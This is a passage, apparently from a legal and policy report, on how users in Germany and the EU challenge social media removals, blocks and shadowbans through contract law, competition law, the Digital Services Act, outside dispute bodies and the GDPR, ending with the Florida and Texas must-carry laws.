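The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, settled much of the law on these claims on 29 July 2021 in two cases, III ZR 179/20 and III ZR 192/20. Both concerned comments about migrants that Facebook had deleted as hate speech in August 2018. In the first, a woman wrote that murders by Islamic immigrants had no consequences and that migrants could murder and rape in Germany without anyone caring. In the second, a user commented on a video of someone with a migrant background refusing a policewoman's check, writing that such people would never integrate and could only murder, steal and riot. Facebook also temporarily blocked both users from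 posting, commenting and sending messages. UK Human Rights Blog's *Germany’s federal court declares Facebook’s hate speech curbs to be in breach* (2021), which translates the court's press release, reports that both users had lost on appeal.

The Court first held that Facebook's rules formed part of the contract, because both users had clicked "I agree" in a pop-up window when Facebook changed its terms in April 2018.

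The Court then had to decide whether Facebook owed its users the same freedom of speech as the state does. It accepted that Facebook dominated its market, that switching to another network was hard, and that access to Facebook considerably affected how part of the population participated in social life. But it did not think this made Facebook comparable to the old state postal service, because Facebook is an important place to communicate on the internet but people do not need it to get online.

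The Court also weighed Facebook's rights. Facebook's freedom to run a business covers rules against aggressive language, because such language might put off users and advertisers. The Court treated the rules, and the deletion of posts under them, as Facebook's own expression of opinion. This resembles the US Supreme Court's view in *Moody*, although the German judges weighed the platform's expression against that of its users. They also considered other users' interest in a respectful discussion and Facebook's interest in avoiding liability.

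After weighing the competing interests, the Court held that Facebook may set rules stricter than the criminal law, delete posts that break them and temporarily block the users who posted them. The Court reasoned that considering only users' freedom of expression would in effect have given Facebook the obligations of a state.

This power has limits. Facebook needs a factual reason for each removal or block, and its rules must refer to objective circumstances that someone else can check. A vague fear that a post might cause trouble is not enough. To make sure that users can contest a decision, Facebook must also commit itself in its terms to the following procedure:

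- It tells the user about a removed post, at the latest promptly afterwards, and about a planned account block in advance.
- It gives the reason.
- It allows the user to reply.
- It then makes a new decision, which can lead to the post's return.

OLG Düsseldorf (2025), a later judgment by the higher regional court (*Oberlandesgericht*, or OLG) in Düsseldorf, explains why the timing differs. Removing a post ends an ongoing violation, so Facebook may act first and hear the user later. A block stops the user from posting anything, and it is meant to punish a past violation and prevent future ones. The Federal Court saw no reason for Facebook to block users before hearing them, except in a few narrow cases that its terms must specify. Facebook must also keep removed material until the procedure is over, because otherwise there might be nothing left to restore.

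Facebook's 2018 terms contained no binding procedure of this kind and left Facebook wide discretion over whether to tell users about a removal. The Court therefore declared the clauses on removal and blocking void under section 307. Without them, Facebook had no contractual basis for its actions, although it could have written valid clauses that allowed it to delete the same comments. The Court ordered Facebook to restore both comments. In the first case, it also prohibited Facebook from blocking the woman or deleting the comment if she posted it again.

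According to Etteldorf's *Federal Supreme Court finds Facebook terms of use ineffective* (2021), the rulings extended protections like those in the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) to posts that break a network's rules but are not criminal. This partly filled the gap that section 3b of the Act had left for such removals.

Both sides could claim a victory. The digital industry association Bitkom (2021) welcomed the confirmation that networks may set stricter rules than the criminal law. Härting thought that Facebook had lost both cases but could live well with the result. Facebook's lawyer, however, called the requirement to hear users before a block "completely impractical" when there were hundreds of cases a day. That volume makes hearings expensive, but it also means that even a small error rate affects many people.

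### What one user won in Munich

On 17 March 2026 the higher regional court in Munich decided case 18 U 3495/24 Pre e, which shows how the 2021 rulings work for an ordinary user. Facebook had removed several of the user's posts between December 2021 and June 2022, restricted his account each time and permanently deactivated it on 30 September 2022. He appealed after a regional court ruled on his claim in September 2024.

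In *Mangels Anhörung unwirksame Löschung von Beiträgen in sozialen Netzwerken* (2026), OLG München ordered Facebook to restore three of a user's posts, from 20 December 2021, 26 December 2021 and 10 June 2022. It also prohibited Facebook from deleting these posts, or two others from June 2022, if he published them again in the same context, and from restricting his account because of them. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €250,000.

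Facebook also had to restore the account. The court treated the permanent deactivation as a termination of the contract without notice, which requires an important reason that the terminating party has to prove. Facebook cited a post from the day before the deactivation but had since deleted it, so nobody could check whether the post had broken the rules. The court held this uncertainty against Facebook. It also rejected the argument that the man had broken the rules by opening a second account, since he had only done so because Facebook had wrongly closed the first.

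Facebook had introduced new terms in July 2022, which it said contained the required procedure. The court did not examine whether they did, because the new terms could not justify earlier removals and the man had not agreed to them despite repeated requests. Facebook argued that he had accepted them by continuing to use the service, but the court disagreed. The old contract therefore still applied, without a valid removal clause. A platform can avoid this problem by making agreement a condition of further use, as Facebook said it had done in 2018.

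The man lost on many other points, several of them because he had not been specific enough:

- He wanted a general ban on future blocks without notice and a hearing. The court found this too vague, because a later court would have had to work out what it prohibited.
- He wanted Facebook to delete its internal records of violations, but did not identify which ones.
- He wanted his account back with all its connections to other users. The court said he had to list them, and could first have demanded the information from Facebook if he did not know them.
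- He wanted a link to a lawyer's video restored along with one of the posts, but had not shown the court the video.
- He wanted about €2,970 for legal fees from before the lawsuit, but said too late that he had paid them.

He also lost his claim over a photo showing a Wolfsangel, a symbol once used by Nazi organisations and later by a banned youth group. Facebook had taken the photo down to check whether it was criminal and put it back the same day. The court held that a network may temporarily remove a post for such a check, whatever its terms say.

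German courts generally divide costs according to how much each side wins, so the man had to pay 64% of the costs and Facebook 36%. The court valued the account at €10,000, the claim to have posts restored at €1,500 and the failed claim for a general ban at €6,000. A user who asks for less and describes it precisely might pay a much smaller share.

The first post had been offline for more than four years when the court ordered it restored, and the account had been closed for nearly three and a half years. The man got his posts back, but few people will still look for a comment from December 2021. The missing connections may matter more, since an account without them has lost much of its audience.

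A platform might also be able to close a restored account later. The Nuremberg court noted in 2020 that either side can normally end a contract without a fixed term by giving notice, even if the contract has no clause on this. The court left open how much notice Facebook would have to give and whether it would need a justified interest. If other courts follow this view, a platform that cannot prove an important reason for closing an account immediately may still be able to end the contract with notice.

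The Munich judges also did not decide which standard applies now that the EU's Digital Services Act is in force. They did not have to, because Facebook's old terms satisfied neither the 2021 rulings nor Article 20 of the Act, which requires platforms to have an internal complaints system. The Federal Court generally requires a hearing before an account is blocked, while a complaint under Article 20 comes after the decision. If the Act replaces the German standard, users may lose their right to be heard before the block takes effect.

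### Getting a channel back within months

A user can get an order much faster in urgent proceedings, in which the court makes a temporary decision and leaves the full dispute for later. In November 2024 a video platform blocked three of a man's channels for alleged spam, deceptive practices and fraud. In January 2025 it blocked three more, which he said earned him €90,000 a month. The platform argued that he had circumvented the first blocks, in breach of its terms, by continuing to use his remaining channels.

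In July 2025, about six months after the block, the Higher Regional Court of Bamberg ordered the platform to restore the three channels (OLG Bamberg, *Freischaltung von Social-Media-Kanälen im Eilverfahren*, 2025). The dispute was over the word "circumvent" in the platform's terms. An average user could understand it to mean continuing the prohibited activity on another channel, while the platform took it to mean using any other channel at all. German law resolves such doubts in standard terms in favour of the customer, and the platform had not claimed that anything on the three channels broke its rules.

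The man also had to show that he could not wait for a full trial. The court accepted that he lived on the advertising income, had employees to pay and was losing followers, while the platform had not named any concrete harm from restoring the channels. It limited the order to 31 January 2027, by when it expected he could get a judgment in ordinary proceedings. He had to pay a quarter of the costs because he had asked for more than the court granted. Someone who posts for pleasure would find it harder to prove urgency, although Der III. Weg did so by pointing to an election.

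### The competition law claim

Meta's terms let European consumers sue in their home country, but require other users, such as businesses and associations, to sue in Ireland under Irish law. These users may be able to avoid this clause by relying on competition law.

Filmwerkstatt Düsseldorf, a non-profit film association, used Facebook to advertise its events to about 4,000 followers. In December 2021 it uploaded a still of Indigenous people in traditional dress from the Oscar-nominated film *Embrace of the Serpent*. Shortly afterwards Facebook blocked the page. In an automated email, Facebook said that the account had broken the Community Standards and offered a review within 30 days. The association requested one that day and tried again several times. In mid-January Facebook stated on its login page that a review was no longer possible because the deactivation was too long ago.

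The association sued in February 2023, and Meta restored the page that May. Meta said that it had removed 17 posts from the page on the day of the block and had recorded a violation of its ban on nude images of children. It could no longer determine what the posts contained and admitted that it might have made a mistake. The regional court, LG Düsseldorf, ruled for the association in July 2024, and OLG Düsseldorf dismissed Meta's appeal on 2 April 2025.

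The appeal court relied on section 19 of the German competition act, which prohibits a dominant company from unfairly hindering another business. It defined the market narrowly, as Facebook's offer of pages to organisations that want to reach its private users. Meta has no competitor in this market because no other company can provide access to people on Facebook. It therefore made no difference that the association could advertise elsewhere, as Meta had objected. The association counted as a business despite its non-profit status because it offered events on a market.

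The court used the procedure from the 2021 rulings to decide whether the block was unfair. Meta had given the association no specific reason and no real chance to respond, before or after the block. That was enough to make the block unfair, whether or not Meta had meant to harm the association. The court did not trust Meta's new terms to prevent a repetition, because Meta had blocked the page in this way five months after the Federal Court told it not to. The claim did not depend on the contract, so the clause about Irish courts did not cover it. Meta had to pay the full costs of the proceedings and €627.13 in earlier lawyers' fees.

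A court in Frankfurt went further in an order of 14 July 2026 (case number 11 W 12/26). *OLG Frankfurt*, by the law firm LHR, describes the order. LHR represented the applicant, an influencer living in Cyprus with almost a million Instagram followers, many of them German speakers. According to the firm, Meta deactivated her account on 28 April without identifying the content or rule concerned, and rejected her appeal two days later. On 4 June, Meta reactivated the account and blocked it again within seconds, now citing intellectual property. A regional court thought German courts had no jurisdiction because she lived abroad.

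The higher court held that it could act because the block prevented her from reaching her audience in Germany. On the merits, it did not decide whether Meta dominated a market, because section 20 of the competition act requires only *relative market power*, which a company has when a particular business depends on it and has no reasonable alternative. The influencer depended on Meta because the block cut her off from her followers and she could not tell them where else to find her. The court considered the block arbitrary because Meta gave no specific reasons and kept changing its general justification. It therefore found that Meta had treated her differently from other businesses without an objective reason.

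This route is promising for someone with a large following. The order came 11 weeks after the first block, and relative market power is easier to show than dominance because it concerns only the relationship between two parties. But LHR advertises its services to people with blocked accounts, so it has an interest in presenting its victory as widely applicable. The order is also only preliminary, and nobody contested the influencer's account of events because Meta did not respond in the appeal. A court that hears from both sides might find that Meta had a reason for the blocks.

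Private users may not benefit from either decision. OLG Düsseldorf relied on harm to the association's business, and distinguished an earlier Hamburg case because it concerned a private consumer. A person who uses Facebook only to talk to friends will usually have to rely on the contract. (Whether the two claims also reach users of AI services depends on the terms and on how easily a user can switch.)

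### Do these claims reward procedural slips?

Critics can object that a user may win because of a flaw in a company's terms, however hateful the post. The Federal Court ordered Facebook to restore the two comments from the 2021 cases, although Härting wrote that nobody would deny they were hate speech. The National's *Facebook acted illegally in taking down racist posts* (2021) reported that the ruling complicated the work of antiracism campaigners, who had demanded faster action from Facebook.

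This is largely right about the 2021 cases. If the comments broke valid rules against hate speech, deleting them was not over-blocking as defined here, and the users benefited from a remedy meant for people whose posts broke no rule. The Munich court took the principle further. One of the man's posts was offline only until Facebook had reviewed its decision and restored it, but the court still found a breach because the old terms did not allow Facebook to remove a post even temporarily while checking whether it broke the rules.

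Facebook made a similar objection in Munich, arguing that the user had broken the rules himself and was acting in bad faith by relying on the clause being void. The court answered that Facebook could have changed its terms and then deleted rule-breaking posts through a proper procedure. Facebook had not followed the required procedure in practice either. In the meantime, it could still delete criminal posts and posts that violated other people's personality rights, which include protection against serious insults. The users' advantage is therefore limited to lawful posts, and it should shrink as more users agree to valid terms.

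A court could instead order the company to hear the user and decide again, while the post stays offline. This would fit the error more closely, but a company could then ignore the procedure until someone sued, and would only have to hold the hearing it had skipped. Restoring the post gives the company a reason to change its terms for everyone, though it also means that some hateful but lawful posts return.

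The objection is weaker for the other cases. The Berlin court upheld the claim over the YouTube video because the video had broken no guideline, and the Bamberg court restored the channels because their owner had not violated the terms as a customer would understand them. The Düsseldorf court ordered Meta not to block the page again without reasons or a hearing, so Meta can still block it for a good reason after hearing the association. The missing procedure also mattered in practice, because by the time Meta looked into the case, it could no longer tell what the 17 posts had shown. It could neither defend its decision nor rule out that it had mistaken scenes from a film for child nudity.

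## Reasons, appeals and outside review under the EU Digital Services Act

A German user who sues over a deleted post may wait years for a judgment. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) offers users in every member state an explanation, an appeal to the platform and an outside review, all quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit. It does not give them a full right to have posts restored. A platform must reverse a decision when a user's complaint shows that it was wrong, but the platform judges whether the complaint shows this, and the outside reviewers cannot overrule it.

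### One photo's way through the Act

In December 2025 a Czech photographer contested Facebook's removal of an artistic nude. The photo showed a person with blurred nipples, which Meta's rules allow. Appeals Centre Europe, a review body in Dublin, disagreed with the removal and recommended restoring the photo for adults only. Meta put it back in March 2026, according to the centre's *Transparency Report* (2026). Five articles of the Act matter for a removal like this one.

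According to a European Parliament summary, Article 14 requires a service's terms to state the grounds on which it may restrict users and the tools it uses to do so, including algorithms and human review. The service must also apply its restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to users' fundamental rights. Meta can therefore ban nudity, but if it makes an exception for blurred nipples, it should apply that exception to a photographer's images as it does to anyone else's. It is less clear whether a user can invoke Article 14 against a rule that is too strict, because the duty concerns how a service applies and enforces its restrictions.

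Under Article 17, Facebook owed the photographer a statement of reasons by the time the removal took effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) lists what such a statement must contain:

- what the restriction is, and where and for how long it applies
- the facts behind it
- whether the service used automation to find the content or to decide on it
- which law or rule the content broke, and why
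- how the user can contest the decision.

The duty to give reasons also covers demoted posts, withheld payments and suspended accounts, but not bulk commercial spam. In 2025, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), received more than 2,000 complaints about possible breaches of the Act, most of them about inadequate reasons for moderation decisions or clumsy systems for reporting illegal content. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that Meta still suspends organisations and individuals without a clear explanation.

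Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them by automated means alone. The Act does not apply this rule to the original removal, so a classifier can carry that out by itself. The wording also allows a hurried reviewer to simply agree with the classifier's result.

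An appeal is also of little use if the user cannot explain what went wrong. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding, a year after raising concerns about the company's complaints systems. Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that users who appeal will get a text box for their arguments and can attach up to three files. Ströbele Romero's *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026) counts unjustified account suspensions among the problems the deal leaves unsolved.

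The photographer then used Article 21, which lets a user take the dispute to an *out-of-court dispute settlement body* that a national regulator has certified for up to five years. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that a body must be independent of platforms and users, know the relevant rules, and pay its reviewers the same whoever wins. The user chooses the body and does not have to complain to the platform first. A decision should normally take no more than 90 days. The decision is not binding, but the platform must engage with the body in good faith. The user can still go to court at any stage.

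Article 54 lets users claim compensation for a loss that a service caused by breaching its duties under the Act. It sets no amounts and leaves the details to other EU law and national law. A photographer seeking compensation for months offline would have to prove both a breach and a loss, such as a missed sale.

### Which services owe which duties

The duties depend on what a service does with its users' material. An *intermediary service*, such as an internet access provider or a social network, transmits or stores information for other people. A *host*, such as a cloud storage company, stores information at a user's request. An *online platform* is a host that also spreads the information to the public at the user's request.

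| Article | Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Clear terms, fairly applied | All intermediary services |
| 17 | Statement of reasons | Hosts, including online platforms |
| 20 | Internal complaints system | Online platforms, except small companies |
| 21 | Good-faith engagement with outside review | Online platforms, except small companies |
| 54 | Compensation for breaches of the Act | All intermediary services |

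A cloud storage company that deletes a customer's private files must give the customer reasons, but it doesn't have to offer an appeal or outside review. The small-company exemption from Articles 20 and 21 covers companies with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, so it will usually cover a hobbyists' forum. Search engines have separate duties under the Act, and the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

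### Nearly 50 million reversals

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaints systems in the Act's first two years, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them. Users therefore regained posts, accounts or visibility nearly 50 million times without a lawyer, and no court or outside body could handle even a small part of that volume.

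In the first half of 2025, platforms based 99% of their decisions on their own terms rather than on reports of illegal content. As under NetzDG, some of the material removed under those terms may also have been illegal. Even so, a user who wants a post restored will usually have to argue about what the company's rule means, because proving that the post was lawful won't be enough.

The users who appeal are not a random sample, so the 30% figure doesn't show that platforms get almost a third of their decisions wrong. The same limit applies to Anthropic's overturned bans. Suppose two platforms each remove a million posts and decide every appeal correctly.

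| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 20,000 (2%) | 200,000 (20%) |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 30% | 30% |

Two platforms can have identical appeal statistics even if one makes ten times as many mistakes as the other. This could happen if 30% of wronged users appeal on the more accurate platform but only 3% do on the other, perhaps because the form is hard to find or the notice doesn't mention it. The reversal rate would reveal the error rate only if users with good and bad cases were equally likely to appeal. Users with bad cases are probably less likely to appeal, since someone who knowingly posted a scam has less reason to bother, and this raises the reversal rate. Appeal statistics also omit users who never learn of a restriction, because they can't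 appeal it.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and a platform may restore a borderline post because that is less trouble than defending the removal. The 50 million reversals still give a rough minimum for the number of decisions that platforms no longer stood by. Measuring the error rate would require people to re-examine a random sample of all decisions, appealed or not, without knowing the original outcomes.

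### What the outside reviewers found

Appeals Centre Europe handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It mainly checks whether a platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made more than 10,200 decisions. The decisions took 65 days on average.

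The Centre could examine the removed material in nearly 600 disputes, and it disagreed with the platform in 52% of them. The share was 65% for removals under rules on restricted goods and services and 48% for adult nudity. The Centre also hears complaints about material that a platform has left up, and there it disagreed even more often, in 63% of more than 2,100 cases. Platforms evidently make both kinds of error in the disputes that reach the Centre. (The Commission also reports a figure of 52%, but this covers all closed cases of several review bodies in the first half of 2025.)

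When a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default. It did so 7,378 times, in 72% of all its decisions. Default decisions do not assess whether the platform was right, and they restore the user's account only if the platform chooses to act on them.

Suspended accounts were the main problem. Facebook and Instagram users submitted more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspensions, but Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100. Across all platforms, the Centre examined fewer than 150 suspensions and disagreed with 35% of them. This rate is weak evidence that suspensions are more accurate than removals, because the platforms controlled which cases the Centre could examine and may have found it easier to supply evidence for justified suspensions.

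Appeals Centre Europe says that platforms sometimes claim they cannot locate the content, or send only the user's profile text. Platforms may also have legitimate concerns about giving personal data to a new organisation. *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* quotes YouTube as saying, in reply to an earlier report, that the Centre had not set up the necessary privacy safeguards. The two have since resolved this with a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun to send content.

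User Rights, a review body in Berlin, found the platform's original decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded in 2025. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, also gives a figure of 72.1% for cases with a substantive legal review. In disputes over restricted content where the platform was supposed to supply the material, User Rights based 66% of its decisions on missing information, and nearly all of these favoured the user. Such default decisions can greatly inflate the overall figure. At Appeals Centre Europe, including defaults would raise the rate of disagreement with platforms from 59% to 88%. Because the 84.4% includes cases that platforms did not defend, 72.1% is the better guide to how often the reviewers rejected a decision on its merits.

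### What happens after a decision

TikTok users were much more likely than Facebook users to benefit from a favourable decision. By User Rights' count, the final outcome matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of TikTok cases and about 13% of Meta cases. These figures include cases in which the reviewers agreed with the platform, so it had nothing to change. Complainants got what they wanted, either through a decision or because the platform gave in early, in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and fewer than 7% at Meta.

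Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice. Both organizations have an interest in a larger role for outside review, so their interpretation calls for some care. But bias does not easily explain the gap between TikTok and Meta, because User Rights applied the same measure to both.

Hughes (2026), who runs Appeals Centre Europe, argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that non-binding decisions still matter. Platforms have to engage in good faith, which Hughes takes to mean considering each decision and telling the user what they did about it. The Act also names compliance with such decisions as one way for very large platforms to reduce the systemic risks of their services, so the Commission could investigate a pattern of ignored decisions. The argument is reasonable as far as regulators are concerned, but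 it offers little to someone whose account stays closed in the meantime. A well-reasoned decision may still help that person in court.

In November 2026, the European Commission published *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, prepared by outside researchers. The study lists five areas of difficulty: which disputes are eligible, how platforms share case information, how they tell users about the dispute settlement bodies, what the bodies charge, and whether platforms carry out decisions. It found that the system is operational but depends on better cooperation. A wider evaluation of the Act will also examine complaints and outside review. *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* gives November 2027 as the target for completing that evaluation.

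### Who should pay for a review

The Act allows review bodies to charge users a small fee, but in practice they compete for users and charge nothing. Hungary's body charged about €10 until a regulatory change abolished the fee in March 2026. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, count eleven certified bodies, all free to users, with the platform paying whether it wins or loses. *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), by the technology industry association CCIA Europe, says that a platform must also cover a winning user's reasonable expenses.

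Article 21 differs from the design that inspired it. In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec recreated content moderation as a laboratory game and gave players a way to contest decisions. Access to a dispute process made the platform's decisions more accurate. But in the game the outcome was binding, and complainants paid a small but noticeable fee. The platform refunded the fee and paid for the review only if the complaint succeeded.

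Under those rules a platform pays only for its mistakes, so it saves money by avoiding them. Under current practice, a platform pays for the review even when its decision was right, and can ignore the result when its decision was wrong. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the system now rewards quantity over quality, and they want researchers to study its effects soon. They write from the position of the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, which runs a working group of platforms, and platforms would save money if users paid.

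They are right that the incentive is weaker, though platforms can still save on fees by making fewer mistakes, which would lead to fewer disputes. Charging users a fee would deter many with a good case, since few people would risk even €10 on a deleted comment. The evidence doesn't point to a flood of complaints either. Appeals Centre Europe received about 24,000 disputes in a year, while users sent 165 million complaints to the platforms in two years. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), a new body that opened in September 2026, says that platforms will pay the costs of decisions against them. If it charges them nothing when they win, it will restore part of the incentive without charging users. However, it handles only disputes about illegal content, which platforms rarely cite as the ground for their decisions.

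### Mekić v. X

Two court cases from the summer of 2024 concern *shadowbans*, in which a platform makes a user's posts or account harder to find without telling the user. The user can still log in and post, and may think that nobody is interested.

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral student and entrepreneur with more than 20,000 followers on X, posted that a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse material disregarded privacy. X's automated systems associated the post with child sexual exploitation and hid his account from search suggestions. He learned of this when other users told him they could no longer find him.

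Mekić asked X for an explanation. X first replied that it was reviewing his request, and a month later sent a general statement that its systems sometimes restricted accounts temporarily, without saying whether they had restricted his. In January 2024 X's lawyers confirmed that the post had triggered a restriction and that X had lifted it after a review. Mekić had sued by then, without a lawyer, using a European procedure for claims of up to €5,000. He sought $1.87, the share of his X Premium subscription for the time his account was hidden.

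X argued that appearing in search was not an essential part of its service and that its terms allowed it to limit any function. The Amsterdam District Court rejected this defence on 5 July 2024. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, explains that the clause would have let X suspend a paid service at any time without a reason, which is contrary to the EU's Unfair Terms Directive. The judge raised the directive even though Mekić had not relied on it. Like the German Federal Court of Justice in the Facebook cases, the Amsterdam court did not let the company rely on its terms, so X had no contractual excuse for failing to provide what Mekić had paid for.

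X also denied that it owed a statement of reasons, arguing that explaining every restriction would be a disproportionate burden at its size. The court found no such exception in Article 17, which expressly covers restrictions of visibility, and held that X's first replies had been too vague. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, takes the burden more seriously than the court did, since explanations cost money and might help spammers evade detection. But Leerssen considers this a remote concern while so many users receive no explanation.

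The court awarded Mekić the $1.87 and his costs. It also ordered X to give him a proper point of contact, which Article 12 of the Act requires. It did not order X to issue a statement of reasons, because he had learned the reasons during the lawsuit. One day earlier, in a separate case, the same court had ordered X to answer his requests for data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or pay €4,000 for each day of delay.

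Leerssen describes the $1.87 as the first damages award under the DSA. But the claim was for a subscription that X had not fulfilled, so the award is a poor guide to what other users could recover under Article 54. The court did not have to decide whether a user who pays nothing can get damages for a wrongful restriction, or whether a missing statement of reasons is enough for damages when the restriction itself was justified. Mekić also had unusually good evidence, because anyone can search for a name and see whether it comes up, and X admitted its mistake. A user whose posts appear lower in other people's feeds would find it much harder to prove the restriction.

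### Vandendriessche v. Meta

Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, won far more. In early 2021 Meta restricted his Facebook pages, citing hate speech, support for dangerous people and hate organisations, and bullying. The restrictions included a cut in *organic reach*, the number of people who see posts without paid advertising. A lower court held that Belgian courts had no jurisdiction, but the Court of Appeal in Ghent took the case. Its interim order required Meta to lift the shadowban or pay €1,000 an hour. It gave its final judgment on 3 June 2024.

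The court relied on contract law and the GDPR because the facts predate the DSA. *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* (Stolle, 2024) explains the court's reasoning. As in Germany, freedom of expression counted only indirectly, in this case through the duty to perform a contract in good faith.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts companies' use of fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. A company relying on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22.

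Applying the article, the Ghent court first asked whether a human had been involved, and Meta could show this for only one of the sanctions. The court then found that deleting individual posts and adding warnings to the page did not affect Vandendriessche significantly enough, but that the shadowban did, because a politician depends on reaching people. It considered the exception for contracts, since Meta needs to enforce its rules to keep users safe, but Meta could not rely on it because it had provided neither human involvement nor a way to contest the shadowban.

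Meta had also breached Article 13 of the GDPR, which requires a company to tell people about such automated decisions, the logic behind them and their likely consequences. Its privacy policy mentioned "automated processing", but this was not enough. The breach made the other sanctions unlawful too, including deletions that Meta's rules allowed.

The court compared several of the deleted posts with Facebook's Community Standards. One post showed the victim of a terrorist attack but condemned the attack, so the court found that Meta had been wrong to remove it. The court also found that Meta had correctly applied its rules to posts showing the character Zwarte Piet in blackface, posts about Nazi book burnings, and a picture of someone who appeared to be relieving themselves in public.

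The shadowban also breached the duty of good faith. The court considered its timing, length and severity, and the fact that Meta told users when they had broken a rule but not what the consequences would be. It also noted that Meta had restricted the free reach of Vandendriessche's posts but not his paid advertisements. This gave the impression that Meta imposed only sanctions that cost it nothing or even earned it money.

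That observation led the court to award Vandendriessche his 2021 costs for advertisements aimed at his own followers, who would otherwise have seen more of his posts for free. The court also recognised that Meta's warnings had probably harmed his reputation. Leerssen gives the total as €27,279.03. Vandendriessche also sought compensation for later years and produced figures showing that his reach had never fully recovered. Meta replied that it had reduced the distribution of social content across the whole platform in 2021 and that many factors affect reach. The court found that he had not proved a continuing shadowban, although only Meta has the full data on that question.

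Much of this case falls outside over-blocking as defined here, since most of the posts the court examined broke Meta's rules. Meta lost mainly because it had punished him automatically, in secret and without an appeal. The judgment therefore supports fair procedure more strongly than a right to keep particular posts online. The court also warned that the ruling would not automatically apply to other violations of Facebook's rules.

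The main obstacle for other users is showing a significant effect, which is easier for a politician with an advertising budget than for someone who posts holiday pictures. The data protection authorities may take a broader view than the Ghent court did. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the board that coordinates these authorities, do not rule out that a recommender system makes an Article 22 "decision" merely by choosing what to show a user, especially if the consequences can be serious. Unlike the DSA's appeal rules, Article 22 also applies to companies that process personal data without running an online platform.

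## Must-carry laws and the free speech objection to them

The judgment for Vandendriessche rested mainly on fair procedure. A procedural duty governs how a company reaches a decision but leaves the decision to the company. A *must-carry claim* is a claim that a private service has to host or show particular material even if it does not want to. If a platform bans a political party it considers extremist, a procedural duty requires it to give the party notice, reasons and a hearing, after which it may confirm the ban. Under a must-carry duty, it would have to restore the party's page.

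In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that imposed both kinds of duty, after Republican politicians had complained for years that large platforms suppressed conservative opinions.

### What Florida and Texas required

Florida's SB 7072 covered services with more than $100 million in annual revenue or at least 100 million monthly users worldwide. It exempted any company that owned a large Florida theme park, as the judge noted in *Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, 2021). The legislature repealed that exemption a year later, during a dispute with Disney.

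Platforms faced a fine of $250,000 a day for deliberately banning a candidate for statewide office. They also could not use algorithms to move posts by or about candidates up or down, or restrict a "journalistic enterprise" because of what it published. The Electronic Frontier Foundation points out that the definition of that term was broad enough to include popular streamers on YouTube and Twitch.

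Texas's HB 20 barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States from blocking, banning, demoting or otherwise restricting anyone because of a viewpoint. The law did not define "viewpoint", according to *NetChoice v. Paxton* by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. It made exceptions for unlawful expression, incitement to crime and some specific threats of violence. Users could sue for a court order or declaration and their legal costs, but not for damages, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

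| | Florida, SB 7072 | Texas, HB 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a removal | Written notice within seven days, with a "thorough rationale" | Notice and reason at the time of removal |
| Appeal to the platform | None | Decision within 14 days, not counting weekends |
| Even application of the rules | Required for all users | Required between viewpoints |
| Speech the platform must carry | Candidates and "journalistic enterprises" | Nearly all lawful viewpoints |
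| What a user could win | Up to $100,000 per claim for a missing notice or inconsistent treatment, among other remedies | A court order and costs |

The carriage duties would have done little for most people affected by over-blocking. Meta removed the dermatology teacher's video because it mistook peeling skin for gore, not because it objected to the teacher's opinions. The viewpoint rule in Texas's HB 20 would not have applied, though the law's appeal process might have helped. HB 20 also let platforms ban whole subjects, so a company that could no longer remove posts encouraging eating disorders while keeping posts that warned against them might have removed both.

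Florida's consistency rule comes closest to a remedy for over-blocking, because it holds a platform to its own standards. But "consistent" is hard to define when moderators make millions of decisions, and the penalties were high. A platform that removed ten million posts in a month could owe $10 million if one removal in 100,000 led to a successful claim.

### *Moody v. NetChoice*

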